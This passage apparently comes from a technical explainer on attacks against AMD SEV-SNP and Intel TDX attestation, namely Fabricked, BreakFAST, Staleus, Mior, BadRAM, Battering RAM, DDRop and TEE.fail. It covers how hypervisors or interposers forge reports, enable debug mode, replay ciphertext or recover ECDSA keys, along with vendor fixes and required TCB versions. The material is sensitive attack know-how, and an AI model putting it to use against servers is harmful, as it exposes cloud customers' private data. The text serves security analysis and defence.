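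RMPocalypse was the first attack on this procedure. Schlüter and Shinde found that the barrier at the cores was missing. A core's writes go into its cache first and reach the memory modules later, so a core could place a false table entry in its cache during set-up. The barrier at the memory controller kept the entry out of memory until the secure processor lifted the barrier. The false entry then moved from the cache to memory and overwrote the correct one. The table's checks did not stop it, because they apply when a core issues a write, and the core had issued this one before the checks began.

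An attacker can take over the whole table by falsifying one entry. Because the table covers its own memory, at least one entry describes the page that contains it. If the attacker changes that entry to mark the page as belonging to the hypervisor, the hypervisor can rewrite all 256 entries on the page. Some of those entries describe neighbouring pages of the table, so the attacker can make those pages writable in the same way and continue until it reaches both ends.

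Schlüter and Shinde confirmed the flaw on Milan, Genoa and Turin processors. They used it to forge reports, turn on debug mode, restore old register contents and insert code into a VM. They told AMD about it on 3 February 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), AMD called the flaw a race condition that could compromise the integrity of a VM's memory, and rated its severity at 5.9 out of 10.

### How Fabricked diverts the secure processor's writes

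*FABRICKED*, a paper by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde for USENIX Security 2026, describes an attack of the same name that makes the secure processor's own writes disappear, whereas RMPocalypse gets a write past that processor.

An EPYC processor consists of several smaller pieces of silicon, which AMD connects with a network called Infinity Fabric. The network's routing rules assign each range of addresses to a destination. Some addresses lead to memory modules. Others lead to devices such as network cards, which make part of their own storage or controls available as if it were memory. The network has separate rules for memory and for devices, and the server sets them in stages as it starts:

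1. The secure processor starts first and sets the rules for memory. The main cores cannot change these.
2. It wakes a main core, which runs the server's UEFI firmware.
3. The UEFI sets the rules for devices, because the maker of the motherboard knows which devices the board has.
4. The UEFI tells the secure processor to lock the device rules, then hands over to the operating system that contains the hypervisor.

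AMD does not sign the UEFI, and SEV-SNP does not rely on it. The researchers removed the UEFI's request to lock the device rules. The server still started with SEV-SNP available, and the hypervisor could then change those rules at any time.

SEV-SNP does not use device addresses for anything critical to security, so this seemed harmless at first. The researchers then tested what else the device rules could affect. When they placed a rule over ordinary memory, the main cores ignored it and read the right data. But when they placed one over the reverse map table, a network card could no longer write to memory. The hardware looks up this table before it allows a device to write, and the device rule had redirected the lookup to an address where nothing responded. In that case the processor's internal network returns a string of ones, which the hardware treats as forbidding the write.

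Requests from the devices' side of the chip thus follow the device rules first and the memory rules second. This includes requests from the secure processor, which is also on that side. Schlüter and colleagues had expected the memory rules to apply to its requests, because AMD's published source code marks them as intended for memory. They could not establish whether this behaviour is due to a hardware bug, a deliberate choice or a signal that gets lost on the way.

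The hypervisor places a device rule that leads nowhere over the table's addresses and then requests set-up. The secure processor writes the table, but the network discards every write, and set-up finishes without an error. The hypervisor then restores the original rule, and the table's memory still holds whatever the hypervisor left there. Zeros are enough, because an all-zero entry marks a page that the hypervisor may write to. SEV-SNP then runs with a table that the hypervisor, its main adversary, can edit.

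To guard against misplaced tables, the secure processor builds a map of all memory and device addresses and checks that the table is in memory and overlaps no device. But it did not check that the UEFI had locked the routing rules, so the hypervisor could change them without affecting the map. Schlüter and colleagues suggest that the secure processor check the lock, or set it itself, and then rebuild the map.

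### A genuine signature on the wrong measurement

Control of the table lets the hypervisor write to any VM's guest context page. The secure processor encrypts that page with a key it generates each time the server restarts, so the hypervisor cannot read the measurement or compute the ciphertext for a new one. It can, however, copy the ciphertext of an existing measurement. The forgery works like this:

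1. The hypervisor starts the harmless VM that the user expects, and copies the encrypted measurement from its guest context page.
2. It starts a malicious VM and lets the user connect to it.
3. Shortly before the malicious VM requests a report, the hypervisor pastes the copy over that VM's own measurement.
4. The secure processor decrypts the page, finds the harmless VM's measurement and signs a report containing it.

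The researchers first requested a report from the malicious VM without interfering, and its measurement differed from that of the harmless image, as it should. After the replacement, the two measurements matched. The forgery succeeded every time. BadRAM had earlier achieved the same result by tampering with a memory module.

A user with a private prompt would have no way to notice. The report contains the random value the user sent and the hash of a public key. Both are authentic because the malicious VM supplied them, and only the measurement is false. The user encrypts the prompt with the malicious VM's key, and the VM decrypts it.

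Fabricked is easier to contain than BadFuse because it does not reveal the signing key. Once AMD has fixed the flaw and raised a version number, a verifier that requires the new version will reject reports from servers with the old firmware.

### Turning on debug mode after the check

An attacker can also use Fabricked against a VM that runs exactly the software the user expects. The report is accurate and shows that debug mode is off, so the user sends the prompt. The hypervisor then turns on debug mode and has the secure processor decrypt the memory that contains the prompt. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, had proposed this kind of attack in a review of SEV-SNP.

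A single bit in the guest context page controls debug mode. The hypervisor cannot read the encrypted bit, but it can overwrite the ciphertext. AES encrypts data in 16-byte blocks, and any change to a block's ciphertext makes the whole block decrypt to values that look random, so the debug bit is as likely to be 1 as 0. The hypervisor alters the block, then commands the secure processor to decrypt some of the VM's memory. If the secure processor rejects the command, the hypervisor alters the block and tries again.

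Each try is like the toss of a coin. The chance of succeeding for the first time on try n is (1/2)ⁿ, so the expected number of tries is

1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + … = 2

Schlüter and colleagues ran the attack 1,006 times. On average, a run needed 1.97 tries and took 1.59 milliseconds, including failed tries. The longest run needed 21 tries. If each try had an even chance of success, only about one in a thousand experiments of this size would include a run that long, so something other than chance may have delayed it.

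Altering the block also scrambles its other settings, but this evidently does not stop the debug command from working. The VM cannot detect the failed attempts or the successful one. With debug mode on, the hypervisor can write to the VM's memory as well as read it, so it could change the program that handles the prompt.

More frequent attestation would give the user little protection against this. A second report would show the wrong policy if the altered ciphertext were still in place, but the request for that report passes through the hypervisor, which could put the original ciphertext back before forwarding the request.

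The researchers tested both attacks on one Turin processor, an EPYC 9135. They had no suitable motherboard for Milan or Genoa. They decided against renting a cloud server because cloud companies restrict firmware changes and a mistake could have disabled the machine.

### BreakFAST and Staleus: attacks from the hypervisor alone

Fabricked requires a modified UEFI. The same research group found two further attacks that require only control of the hypervisor. The group's website classes all three as interconnect corruption attacks (XCA) because they misuse the connections between parts of the chip.

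BreakFAST targets the part of Infinity Fabric that carries settings instead of data. The secure processor uses it, for example, to load encryption keys into the memory controller. The hypervisor is allowed to access only some of these settings. According to XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026), the chip has a movable window that exposes 1 MB of the 4 GB of settings at a time. The hypervisor is not allowed to move the window, and even if it could, the hardware would check its privileges on every access.

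The secure processor has the necessary privileges and attaches them even to ordinary memory requests that do not need them. The hypervisor changes the routing so that one of these requests reaches the control that moves the window. It then redirects another request into the window. The hardware accepts both because they come from the secure processor. This is called a confused-deputy attack, in which someone without authority tricks a component that has it into acting on their behalf.

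The hypervisor can now read and change any setting in the 4 GB. The researchers switched off the protection that keeps devices out of a confidential VM's memory, then forged reports and enabled debug mode. Both attacks succeeded every time on the EPYC 9334, a Genoa processor, and on the EPYC 9135.

AMD (2026), in its May bulletin on EPYC vulnerabilities, divides BreakFAST into two flaws and rates one of them at 8.5, because access to the settings could let an attacker run code on the secure processor. AMD lists that flaw for the EPYC 8004, 9004 and 9005 series but not for Milan. BadFuse begins with the attacker's own code running on the secure processor, and Shen and Qin demonstrated it only on Milan, so whether it works on newer chips is an open question. If AMD's assessment is right, BreakFAST gave attackers a way to reach that starting point on newer chips through software, but this does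 not show that they could also write to the secret fuses there.

XCA's *Staleus* (2026) exploits the caches rather than the routing. A core's cache often holds newer data than the memory module. Normally, when any part of the chip requests data from memory, the hardware first checks whether a cache has a newer copy. *Staleus* shows that the hypervisor could change a setting so that the secure processor's requests skipped this check.

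The secure processor and the main cores then work with different versions of the same memory. The secure processor may read old data from a memory module while a core uses newer data. It may also write to the module while a core's cache holds a different value for the same address. When the cache later writes that value back to memory, it overwrites the secure processor's data, much as the delayed write does in RMPocalypse. The researchers used these effects to forge the guest context page and enable debug mode. They report complete success on the EPYC 9124, a Genoa processor, and on the EPYC 9135.

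AMD's June 2026 bulletin, *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, presents Staleus as less serious. It rates the flaw at 4.0 and states that an attack depends on a race condition and needs precise timing. AMD may be right about the timing, but an attacker who runs the hypervisor decides when the secure processor receives its commands. Given the researchers' success rate, precise timing does not seem to be much of an obstacle.

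AMD's severity ratings for Fabricked and Staleus also leave out the loss of confidentiality, which matters most to someone sending a private prompt. Both ratings count a serious loss of integrity, which describes the first step of the attack, when the attacker changes protected data. The attacker can use that step to turn on debug mode and then read the VM's memory, as the researchers did in both cases. A customer who sorted AMD's bulletins by severity would probably underestimate both attacks.

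### Mior: a graphics card in place of memory

Fabricked discards the secure processor's writes, so the secure processor could detect the missing data by reading the table back after writing it. Mior gets around such a check by redirecting the writes to a location that stores them.

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported Mior in November, together with Skyfall, which reads a VM's data without forging its report. In Mior, the attacker again uses a modified UEFI that leaves the routing unlocked, but diverts the secure processor's requests to a graphics card's memory. The researchers chose a card because they believe the secure processor checks the values it writes by reading them back, and the card can return them. XCA's *Mior* (2026) explains that both reads and writes go to the card, so set-up passes the checks. However, part of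 the real table, including the entry that protects the table itself, never receives its starting values.

The hypervisor can then rewrite the table, as in Fabricked. The researchers enabled debug mode on a VM whose policy prohibited it, and read and wrote the VM's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts across two test runs. In a second test, they copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious VM and obtained reports that described the harmless VM.

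Both tests also worked with ciphertext hiding turned on. In debug mode, the secure processor decrypts the data and gives it to the hypervisor, so the hypervisor doesn't need to read the ciphertext.

The researchers ran Mior on one EPYC 9135. They consider Milan and Genoa potentially affected but had no way to change the UEFI on those servers. They describe Mior as a separate flaw, unrelated to AMD's fix for Fabricked, and found that it also works on firmware that predates the fix. AMD lists new SEV firmware for Mior, dated 12 August 2026. It planned to give server makers the corresponding platform firmware in December, with fixes for embedded processors to follow.

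| Attack | Root cause | What the attacker must control | Processors tested | AMD's fixes for EPYC servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | The secure processor did not check that the routing was locked, and its memory requests follow device rules first | Hypervisor and UEFI | EPYC 9135 | November to December 2025 |
| BreakFAST | The secure processor's ordinary requests carry its full privileges, and the hypervisor could redirect them | Hypervisor | EPYC 9334 and 9135 | November to December 2025 |
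| Staleus | The hypervisor could make the secure processor's requests bypass the caches | Hypervisor | EPYC 9124 and 9135 | November to December 2025 |
| Mior | A device could stand in for memory while the secure processor set up the table | Hypervisor, UEFI and a device such as a graphics card | EPYC 9135 | August to December 2026 |

### Can an attacker really control the UEFI?

Fabricked and Mior require a motherboard that will start with modified UEFI firmware, and the researchers were able to buy one, an ASRock board that accepts custom firmware. Many other motherboards refuse to start with modified firmware, and some have a separate chip that checks for the maker's signature.

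Schlüter and colleagues reply that these safeguards are not connected to SEV-SNP. The secure processor does not communicate with the motherboard's checking chip, so an attestation report cannot show a customer whether the board has one or whether it works. The board's maker is also not among the parties that a customer is meant to trust under SEV-SNP. Large cloud companies often design their own motherboards and can decide which firmware those boards accept.

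AMD's own threat model treats the server's UEFI as untrusted, so attacks that modify it are in scope. The Mior paper makes the same point: "AMD explicitly distrusts the UEFI, thus an attacker can modify the UEFI". AMD has accepted this reasoning in practice by releasing fixes. It responded differently when other researchers read data from the memory bus of a running server. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) calls physical attacks out of scope and announces no plans for a fix.

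How realistic the attack is depends on the attacker. A criminal who breaks into the hypervisor from outside would still have to replace the UEFI and restart the server, which the board's signature check might prevent. A single dishonest employee might face the same obstacle. It would hardly hinder the cloud company itself, which is the party a user with a private prompt most needs protection from. Mior also requires a graphics card, but servers that run large AI models usually have several. Nobody has to open the server, whereas *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) makes writes disappear with a small circuit board attached to the memory.

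It is unclear whether Intel's processors have a comparable weakness. Intel also treats the UEFI as untrusted, but it uses signed modules and microcode on the main cores, rather than a separate secure processor, to check the UEFI's work. Schlüter and colleagues could not test for the weakness because Intel does not publish how its memory routing works. A Project Zero review of TDX considered a malicious UEFI and found no weakness, but the reviewers also complained about the lack of specifications and source code.

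### Cloud companies hear about flaws before their customers

Researchers who find a security flaw usually tell the manufacturer in confidence and wait to publish until users have had time to install a fix. In confidential computing, the cloud company that installs the fix is also the suspected attacker. Schlüter and colleagues point out that the possible attackers must therefore learn of a flaw before the possible victims do. The researchers told only AMD about Fabricked and left AMD to coordinate with everyone else.

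The researchers reported Fabricked on 3 August 2025, and AMD released the fix for Turin to server makers on 26 November. AMD did not publish its bulletin until 14 April 2026, four and a half months later. The same firmware package also fixed BreakFAST and Staleus, which AMD made public on 12 May and 9 June.

Those months gave cloud companies time to update their servers. But a dishonest company could compare the new firmware with the old, work out what AMD had changed, and attack customers who had no reason to demand the update. Publishing the flaw immediately would have been worse, because others could also have attacked servers before a fix existed.

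AMD could shorten the period in which only the customers are uninformed. When it releases a firmware package, it could announce the new minimum TCB version without describing the flaw. Verifiers could start to require that version once their cloud companies had installed it, so customers could check for the fix before the details became public. The announcement would alert other attackers that AMD had fixed something, but anyone who receives the firmware can already find that out.

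### The TCB versions that show a fix

An update protects customers from a dishonest operator only if their verifiers require it. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives the version numbers to require for Fabricked, and the May bulletin gives those for BreakFAST. The relevant parts of the TCB version are the numbers for the secure processor's bootloader, its operating system and its SEV-SNP firmware. The table converts AMD's hexadecimal values to decimal.

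| EPYC series | Firmware package and release to server makers | Minimum for Fabricked | Minimum for BreakFAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7003 (Milan) | MilanPI 1.0.0.J, 2 December 2025 | SEV-SNP firmware 29, and mitigation bit 4 | SEV-SNP firmware 29, and mitigation bit 4 |
| 8004 and 9004 (Genoa) | GenoaPI 1.0.0.H, 15 December 2025 | SEV-SNP firmware 28 | Bootloader 12 |
| 9005 (Turin) | TurinPI 1.0.0.8, 26 November 2025 | SEV-SNP firmware 5 | Secure processor's operating system 2 |

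The Fabricked bulletin says the flaw affects "some Zen 5-based products", which would mean only Turin, but it also lists fixes for Milan and Genoa. The researchers could not test those two generations, so a cautious verifier should apply the minimum to all three.

On Genoa and Turin, the fixes for Fabricked and BreakFAST show up in different parts of the TCB version. A verifier that raised only the minimum for the SEV-SNP firmware would have evidence of the Fabricked fix but not of the BreakFAST fix. AMD delivers both in one package, but a hostile operator might install only part of it, so the verifier should check both numbers. On Milan, the verifier also has to check the mitigation bit in the report's record of active fixes. Even then, the verifier can conclude nothing from the numbers about a Milan server if someone has extracted its root seed with BadFuse.

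AMD's bulletin for Staleus lists the same Genoa and Turin packages but gives no minimum TCB version. A server that meets the minimums for both Fabricked and BreakFAST probably has the Staleus fix too. The verifier cannot be certain, because AMD may have made that fix in a part of the package that those minimums do not cover.

Mior requires a separate minimum version because the fix for Fabricked does not stop it. AMD's fix for Mior dates from August 2026, at least eight months after the packages in the table. A Turin server could therefore meet every requirement in the table and still sign a report containing a measurement that its operator copied from another VM.

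## BadRAM and DDRop: tampering with the memory modules

AMD's fixes for Fabricked and Mior protect the route that the secure processor's requests take across the chip. The requests then leave the chip for ordinary memory modules, which hold the VMs' encrypted data, the reverse map table and the guest context pages. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers at KU Leuven and several partner universities published three attacks on these modules. BadRAM changes the size that a module reports. Battering RAM and DDRop use an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket, to interfere with the traffic.

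### Old data that still decrypts

All three attacks exploit the lack of freshness in server memory encryption. The encryption keeps data secret, but the processor cannot check whether the data it reads back is the latest version.

Suppose the VM that receives the private prompt has a setting at address A. The value 1 means that the VM keeps prompts in a log, and 0 means that it discards them. The VM starts with 1, then changes the setting to 0 because the user asks it to. With K for the VM's key and E for the encryption, the memory module first receives C₁ and then C₂:

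C₁ = E( K, A, 1 )

C₂ = E( K, A, 0 )

An attacker who copied C₁ now puts it back.

| Event | Ciphertext in the module | Value the VM reads |
|---|---|---|
| The VM writes 1 | C₁ | 1 |
| The VM writes 0 | C₂ | 0 |
| The attacker restores C₁ | C₁ | 1 |

The processor decrypts with the same key, address and ciphertext as it did at the start, so it gets a valid 1 and reports no error. The VM starts logging prompts again. The attacker needs only a rough idea of what the VM was doing when it wrote C₁, not the key. Keeping C₂ from reaching the module has the same effect, because C₁ stays in memory.

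The designers knew about this weakness. Intel released its first technology for confidential computing, SGX (Software Guard Extensions), in 2015. SGX isolates single programs, which Intel calls enclaves, instead of whole VMs. Wilke (2025) explains in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* that the original SGX checked the integrity and freshness of memory, but these checks severely limited how much memory it could protect. AMD and Intel chose lighter encryption without freshness checks for SEV-SNP, TDX and a later "scalable" version of SGX.

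These newer designs rely on access rules instead. SEV-SNP stops the hypervisor from writing to a VM's encrypted memory, and TDX and SGX also stop it from reading that memory. The processor enforces these rules by address, and the memory module does not check owners or permissions. The rules therefore work only if each address maps to its own location in memory and every permitted write reaches that location.

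*CacheWarp*, a 2024 attack on SEV-SNP, showed how much harm old data can do. It needed no physical access to the hardware. The hypervisor interrupted the VM at a chosen moment and discarded changes still in the processor's cache, so the VM continued with the previous values. The researchers used this to recover a private RSA key, log in to a server without authentication and gain full administrator rights inside a VM.

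### BadRAM: two addresses for one memory cell

When a server starts, the processor reads each memory module's size, speed and configuration from the module's SPD (serial presence detect) chip, as the University of Birmingham's *Flaw in computer memory leads to global security fixes* describes. The processor has no other source for this information and, before AMD's fix, accepted it without checking. In BadRAM, the attacker rewrites the data on the chip so that the module appears larger than it is.

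A memory module with eight cells needs only three-bit addresses, from 000 to 111. If the module reports sixteen cells, the processor uses four bits. The module ignores the extra bit, so the addresses 0101 and 1101 both reach cell 101. The second address is an alias of the first. Jesse De Meulemeester, one of the two lead researchers, calls the extra bit a ghost bit in an explanation reproduced in Kowatek's *AMD’s trusted execution environment blown wide open by new BadRAM attack*.

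The reverse map table has a separate entry for each of the two addresses. Suppose a confidential VM owns 0101. The processor blocks the hypervisor from writing there. But the table lists 1101 as ordinary memory belonging to the hypervisor, so the processor allows a write to 1101, and that write changes the VM's data in cell 101.

Mixing the address into the encryption does not prevent this. The hypervisor accesses the alias without encryption, so it can copy the raw ciphertext and restore it later. When the VM reads the cell through its usual address, the processor decrypts the old ciphertext with the correct key and address.

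De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) used memory aliases in *BadRAM* to forge attestation reports. They overwrote the encrypted measurement in a malicious VM's guest context page with one saved from a trusted VM's. The ciphertext depends on the physical address, so the attacker has to place the two VMs' context pages at the same address, one after the other. A hypervisor can do this easily because it chooses which page to donate to the secure processor. Fabricked later achieved the same replacement without tampering with the memory modules.

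The equipment cost about $10, and the attacker needed access to the memory module only once, after which the attack ran entirely in software. The method works on common DDR4 and DDR5 modules, the two most recent generations of server memory, according to *When Memory Lies*, the abstract of a talk on the attack.

Some attackers don't need physical access at all. Module makers are supposed to lock the SPD chip against changes, but some leave it open, and software with administrator rights on the server can then rewrite it, as Eclypsium's *BadRAM-ifications* points out. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* names three positions from which an attacker could exploit the flaw:

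- physical access to the module;
- control of the operating system's kernel on a server with a module that does not follow the standard;
- control of the component that approves updates to the server's BIOS.

The last two may explain why AMD fixed BadRAM even though its threat model excludes tampering with hardware. An attacker in either position works through software, and SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand software attacks. AMD rated the flaw at 5.3 out of 10. Like its ratings for Fabricked and Staleus, this score leaves out the loss of confidentiality.

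### A check that runs once

The researchers could not use BadRAM against Intel's newer designs, TDX and scalable SGX, which already had a defence. According to *Rogue Memory*, their website about the attack, trusted firmware on servers with either technology searches the protected memory for aliases during start-up. The memory also holds extra data that marks which addresses are protected.

AMD added a similar check through a firmware update. In principle, the firmware only has to write a value at one address and look for it at others where it should not appear. In the example, a value written at 0101 would also appear at 1101. An SEV-SNP report can show that the server completed this check, so a verifier can refuse a server that has not.

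A start-up check shows only that no aliases existed at that moment. This is enough against BadRAM, because the processor reads a module's size at start-up and organises its addresses accordingly. An attacker who can create an alias later gets past the check, and the attestation report will still correctly state that the server completed it.

### Battering RAM: an alias that appears later

The same research group built a device that does this, the Battering RAM interposer. It sits between the processor and a DDR4 module and at first passes on every signal unchanged. The server starts, finds no aliases and sets up its protection. The attacker then flips a switch, and the interposer redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. The device costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven.

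On AMD processors, DDRop got around the fix for BadRAM. The attacker could again restore old ciphertext and run a VM with a backdoor that its attestation report did not reveal.

The attack was worse for victims on Intel because Scalable SGX encrypts the memory of all its protected programs with one key, whereas SEV-SNP gives each VM its own. An attacker can run their own program under SGX, have the processor encrypt any data they choose, and use the interposer to move the ciphertext into another program's memory, where it decrypts to the attacker's data. The attacker's program can also read the victim's data, because the processor decrypts it with the shared key. Intel (2025) acknowledged that the attack gives arbitrary read and write access to memory protected by SGX. This is also a concern for TDX users, because the program that signs Intel's quotes runs under SGX.

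Neither AMD nor Intel treated Battering RAM as a flaw to fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* credits members of the same group for a report about attackers with access to the motherboard. In it, AMD announced no mitigations because the attack was "outside the scope of the published threat model". Intel also noted that the researchers assumed direct access to the hardware, but added that some Xeon processors have an optional cryptographic integrity mode that gives extra protection against aliases.

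Battering RAM works only with DDR4, as SecurityWeek also reported. Milan is the only main EPYC server generation that combines SEV-SNP with DDR4, since Genoa and Turin use DDR5. A verifier that already rejects Milan because of BadFuse therefore also rejects the AMD servers on which Battering RAM works.

### DDRop: making writes disappear

DDR5 sends addresses and commands in a new format, which makes it impractical for an interposer to swap one address for another. Earlier attacks on confidential computing that used DDR5 interposers only read the traffic. DDRop, which De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed in September 2026, was the first to change it. *REFault* (2025), which shares three authors with DDRop, had already used an interposer to suppress the DDR5 commands that refresh memory cells, but did so to study how easily the cells lose their contents.

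DDRop exploits the way DDR5 handles transmission errors. The processor sends each command with a parity bit, which indicates whether the command should contain an odd or even number of ones. If one bit changes in transit, the parity no longer matches, so the module discards the command and alerts the processor over a separate wire.

The interposer deliberately causes such an error and blocks the alert. The module discards the write command, as the standard requires, so the old ciphertext stays in memory while the processor continues as if the write had succeeded.

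The parts for each device cost $159 in a batch of ten, excluding labour and development. The board takes minutes to install and runs at full DDR5 speed, whereas earlier interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. The researchers tested DDRop against TDX, scalable SGX and SEV-SNP, and the results differ considerably between Intel and AMD.

### What DDRop achieved on Intel TDX

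On TDX, the researchers used a dropped write to gain access to all the server's memory. The attack targets the page tables, which translate a VM's addresses into physical ones. AMD leaves these tables to the hypervisor, but Intel keeps them in encrypted memory, where only the TDX module can change them. The TDX module is trusted Intel firmware that runs on the main cores.

The attacker controls the hypervisor and also runs a confidential VM of their own on the same server. The attack then goes as follows:

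1. The attacker prepares a page of memory so that it contains ciphertext which decrypts to page-table entries of their choice. TDX encrypts a VM's page tables with that VM's key, so the attacker's own VM can help to produce this ciphertext.
2. The hypervisor asks the TDX module to use the page as a new page table for the attacker's VM.
3. The TDX module fills the page with empty entries, and the interposer drops those writes.
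4. The attacker's VM now translates its addresses with the prepared entries, which can point to any physical address in the server.

De Meulemeester and colleagues call this method "100% deterministic", meaning it works every time. It gives the attacker different capabilities depending on which of two integrity modes the server uses.

In the default mode, called logical integrity, the attacker's VM can overwrite the encrypted data of other VMs, including the records where TDX keeps their settings. One of these settings is a debug flag, which serves the same purpose as AMD's debug mode. As in Fabricked, the attacker can only scramble the encrypted flag, so each attempt has a 50% chance of setting it.

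Once the flag is set, the hypervisor copies the victim's memory in readable form. It then restores the record's original ciphertext, so the victim's next report again shows debug mode is off. The researchers also read a victim's private memory in this mode, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

The other mode, which Intel recommended after Battering RAM, is cryptographic integrity. With each piece of data, the processor stores a 28-bit message authentication code (MAC), a check value that only someone with the key can calculate. If one VM overwrites another's data, the MAC does not match the victim's key, and the processor detects the change. This stops the attacker from setting a victim's debug flag.

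Cryptographic integrity does not stop DDRop from forging a quote, however. The attacker changes the record of their own VM. TDX encrypts this record with that VM's key, so the VM can write to it in plaintext, and the processor encrypts the new contents and adds a correct MAC. DDRop replaced the measurement of a malicious VM with that of a legitimate one. When the VM requested a report, the TDX module returned a valid one with the false measurement.

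On TDX the attacker can write any measurement directly, including one copied from a public list of approved images. This is more convenient than the forgeries on AMD, where the attacker can only copy the encrypted measurement of a harmless VM that has run on the same server.

### What DDRop achieved on AMD

On SEV-SNP, DDRop can make a confidential VM work with old data, but De Meulemeester and colleagues report forged attestation only for TDX.

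The attack on a VM's data uses functions that the hypervisor needs to move protected memory. Moving a page means reading its contents and writing them to a new address. If the interposer drops the write, the VM reads whatever was at the new address before. If that was an older page of the same VM, it decrypts to valid data. The attack doesn't require a bug in the VM's software, although how much the attacker gains depends on what the old data controls. In the earlier example, restoring the setting that logs the user's prompts would be enough.

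AMD's reports may be vulnerable to dropped writes, since Fabricked forged them by discarding the secure processor's writes inside the chip. An interposer would have to drop the right writes at the memory module, and nobody has published a demonstration of that, but SEV-SNP has no mechanism to detect the loss.

### How much access an attacker needs

| Attack | Memory | Equipment | Access to the hardware | Result on AMD SEV-SNP | Result on Intel |
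|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | DDR4 and DDR5 | About $10 | Once, to the module; none if its SPD chip is unlocked | Forged reports, until AMD's fix | None on TDX or scalable SGX |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | About $50 | Once, to install the interposer | Undetected backdoors despite the BadRAM fix | Reading and writing of memory that scalable SGX protects |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Once, to install the interposer | VMs that use old data | Forged TDX reports in both modes; debug mode in the default mode |

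All three attacks also require control of the server's software. An outsider would have to take over the hypervisor and get into the data centre, but the cloud company already has access to both. The DDRop paper also mentions technicians and contractors who can reach the server racks, people who tamper with the hardware in transit, and authorities that compel a company to give them access.

None of these people has to stay near the machine. Once the module or interposer is in place, the rest of the attack runs in software, possibly months later and from another country. Anyone who opens the server can see an interposer, but a module programmed with a false size looks like any other. A remote customer cannot inspect the hardware, and the attestation report contains nothing about circuit boards on the memory bus.

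### What freshness would cost

A processor could detect all three attacks if it tracked which version of the data it had written last. A MAC alone is not enough, because the attacker can restore the old MAC together with the old data. Wilke notes that TDX stores its MACs in the same memory modules as the data they protect.

The usual solution is to give each block of data a counter, which increases with every write, and to include it in the MAC:

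tag = MAC( K, address, counter, data )

Suppose the VM changes its logging setting from 1 to 0, and the counter rises from 7 to 8. If the attacker restores the old data and its tag, the check fails because the processor calculates the tag with 8 and gets a different result. The check also fails if an interposer drops the write, because memory still holds version 7. A write through an alias fails too, because the hypervisor cannot calculate a valid tag.

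However, there are far too many counters to keep on the chip, and an attacker can roll back any that are kept in ordinary memory. An integrity tree solves this by protecting groups of counters with further counters, and those with others, until only one small group, the root, is left. The processor keeps the root on the chip. An attacker who restores an old block would have to restore every counter above it, including the root, which they cannot reach.

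A rough calculation shows why this is expensive. Assume that each 64-byte block of data has an 8-byte tag, and that one further block holds the counters for eight blocks below it. The tags take up 1/8 of the size of the data. The counters take up

1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 1/7

Tags and counters together add about 27% to the memory needed, so a server protecting 4 TB of data would need another 1.1 TB for them, compared with 16 GB for AMD's reverse map table.

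The tree also slows the server down. With eight branches at each step, 4 TB of data requires 12 levels of counters, whereas 128 MB requires only 7. In the worst case, the processor has to fetch a tag and 11 blocks of counters from memory to verify one block of data. Every write also changes the counters above it. Caching the counters avoids many of these accesses, but it helps less when programs read and write at scattered addresses across a large memory. Designers can reduce both overheads by using shorter counters and packing more of them into each block.

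A processor could reduce the overhead by building an integrity tree only over the data that attestation depends on. For the reverse map table of a server with 4 TB of memory, the tags and counters would take about 4.3 GB, and the guest context pages would add little. This should prevent forged measurements and changes to the debug setting, but an attacker could still roll back a VM's own data.

Firmware could also read back its most important writes. For example, the TDX module could check that a new page table is empty before using it, which should expose DDRop's dropped writes. A device that stores the writes elsewhere and returns them on request, as the graphics card does in Mior, would pass this check.

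*SecDDR* (2022) proposes a low-overhead alternative that protects the connection between the processor and the memory. It needs support in both, so cloud companies could not add it to existing servers with a firmware update.

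## TEE.fail: a stolen Intel key and another machine's GPU report

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm van Schaik LLC disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that defeats attestation with an interposer that only reads the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the general term for hardware that shields a program from the rest of the machine. From the traffic, the researchers recovered the key that certifies Intel's signing keys. They then combined a forged TDX report with a genuine report from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer, which let the front end of a language model pass verification while running without any protection.

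### What repeated ciphertext gives away

The memory encryption in SEV-SNP, TDX and scalable SGX is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. BadRAM and the active interposers exploit this by making the processor accept old ciphertext. Someone who can only watch the memory bus can also exploit it by recognising ciphertext they have seen before.

Suppose the VM that receives the private prompt records at address A whether the user has a certain illness. Only two ciphertexts can appear there:

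C₁ = E( K, A, yes )

C₂ = E( K, A, no )

An attacker can learn which ciphertext means yes by sending the service their own prompt. If the VM reuses the same address for the next user, the attacker can read that user's answer from the bus without knowing the key K. A list that pairs ciphertexts with their meanings is called a dictionary.

A dictionary is practical only if the data has few possible values. A random 16-byte block can take 2¹²⁸ values, far too many to list. Intel's response to the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), accordingly uses the term "low entropy data", or data that is easy to guess. Although a cryptographic key is long and random, a program that signs with one usually works through a long secret number in small pieces, each with only a few possible values.

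### From one signature to the private key

The signatures in question use ECDSA, a common method based on elliptic curves. For each signature, the program picks a new secret number k and multiplies a fixed public point G on the curve by it. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The program takes r from the point kG and calculates s as

s = k⁻¹ ( h + r d ) mod n

where h is the hash of the message, d is the private key, n is a fixed public number, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the equation and calculate the private key:

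d = r⁻¹ ( s k − h ) mod n

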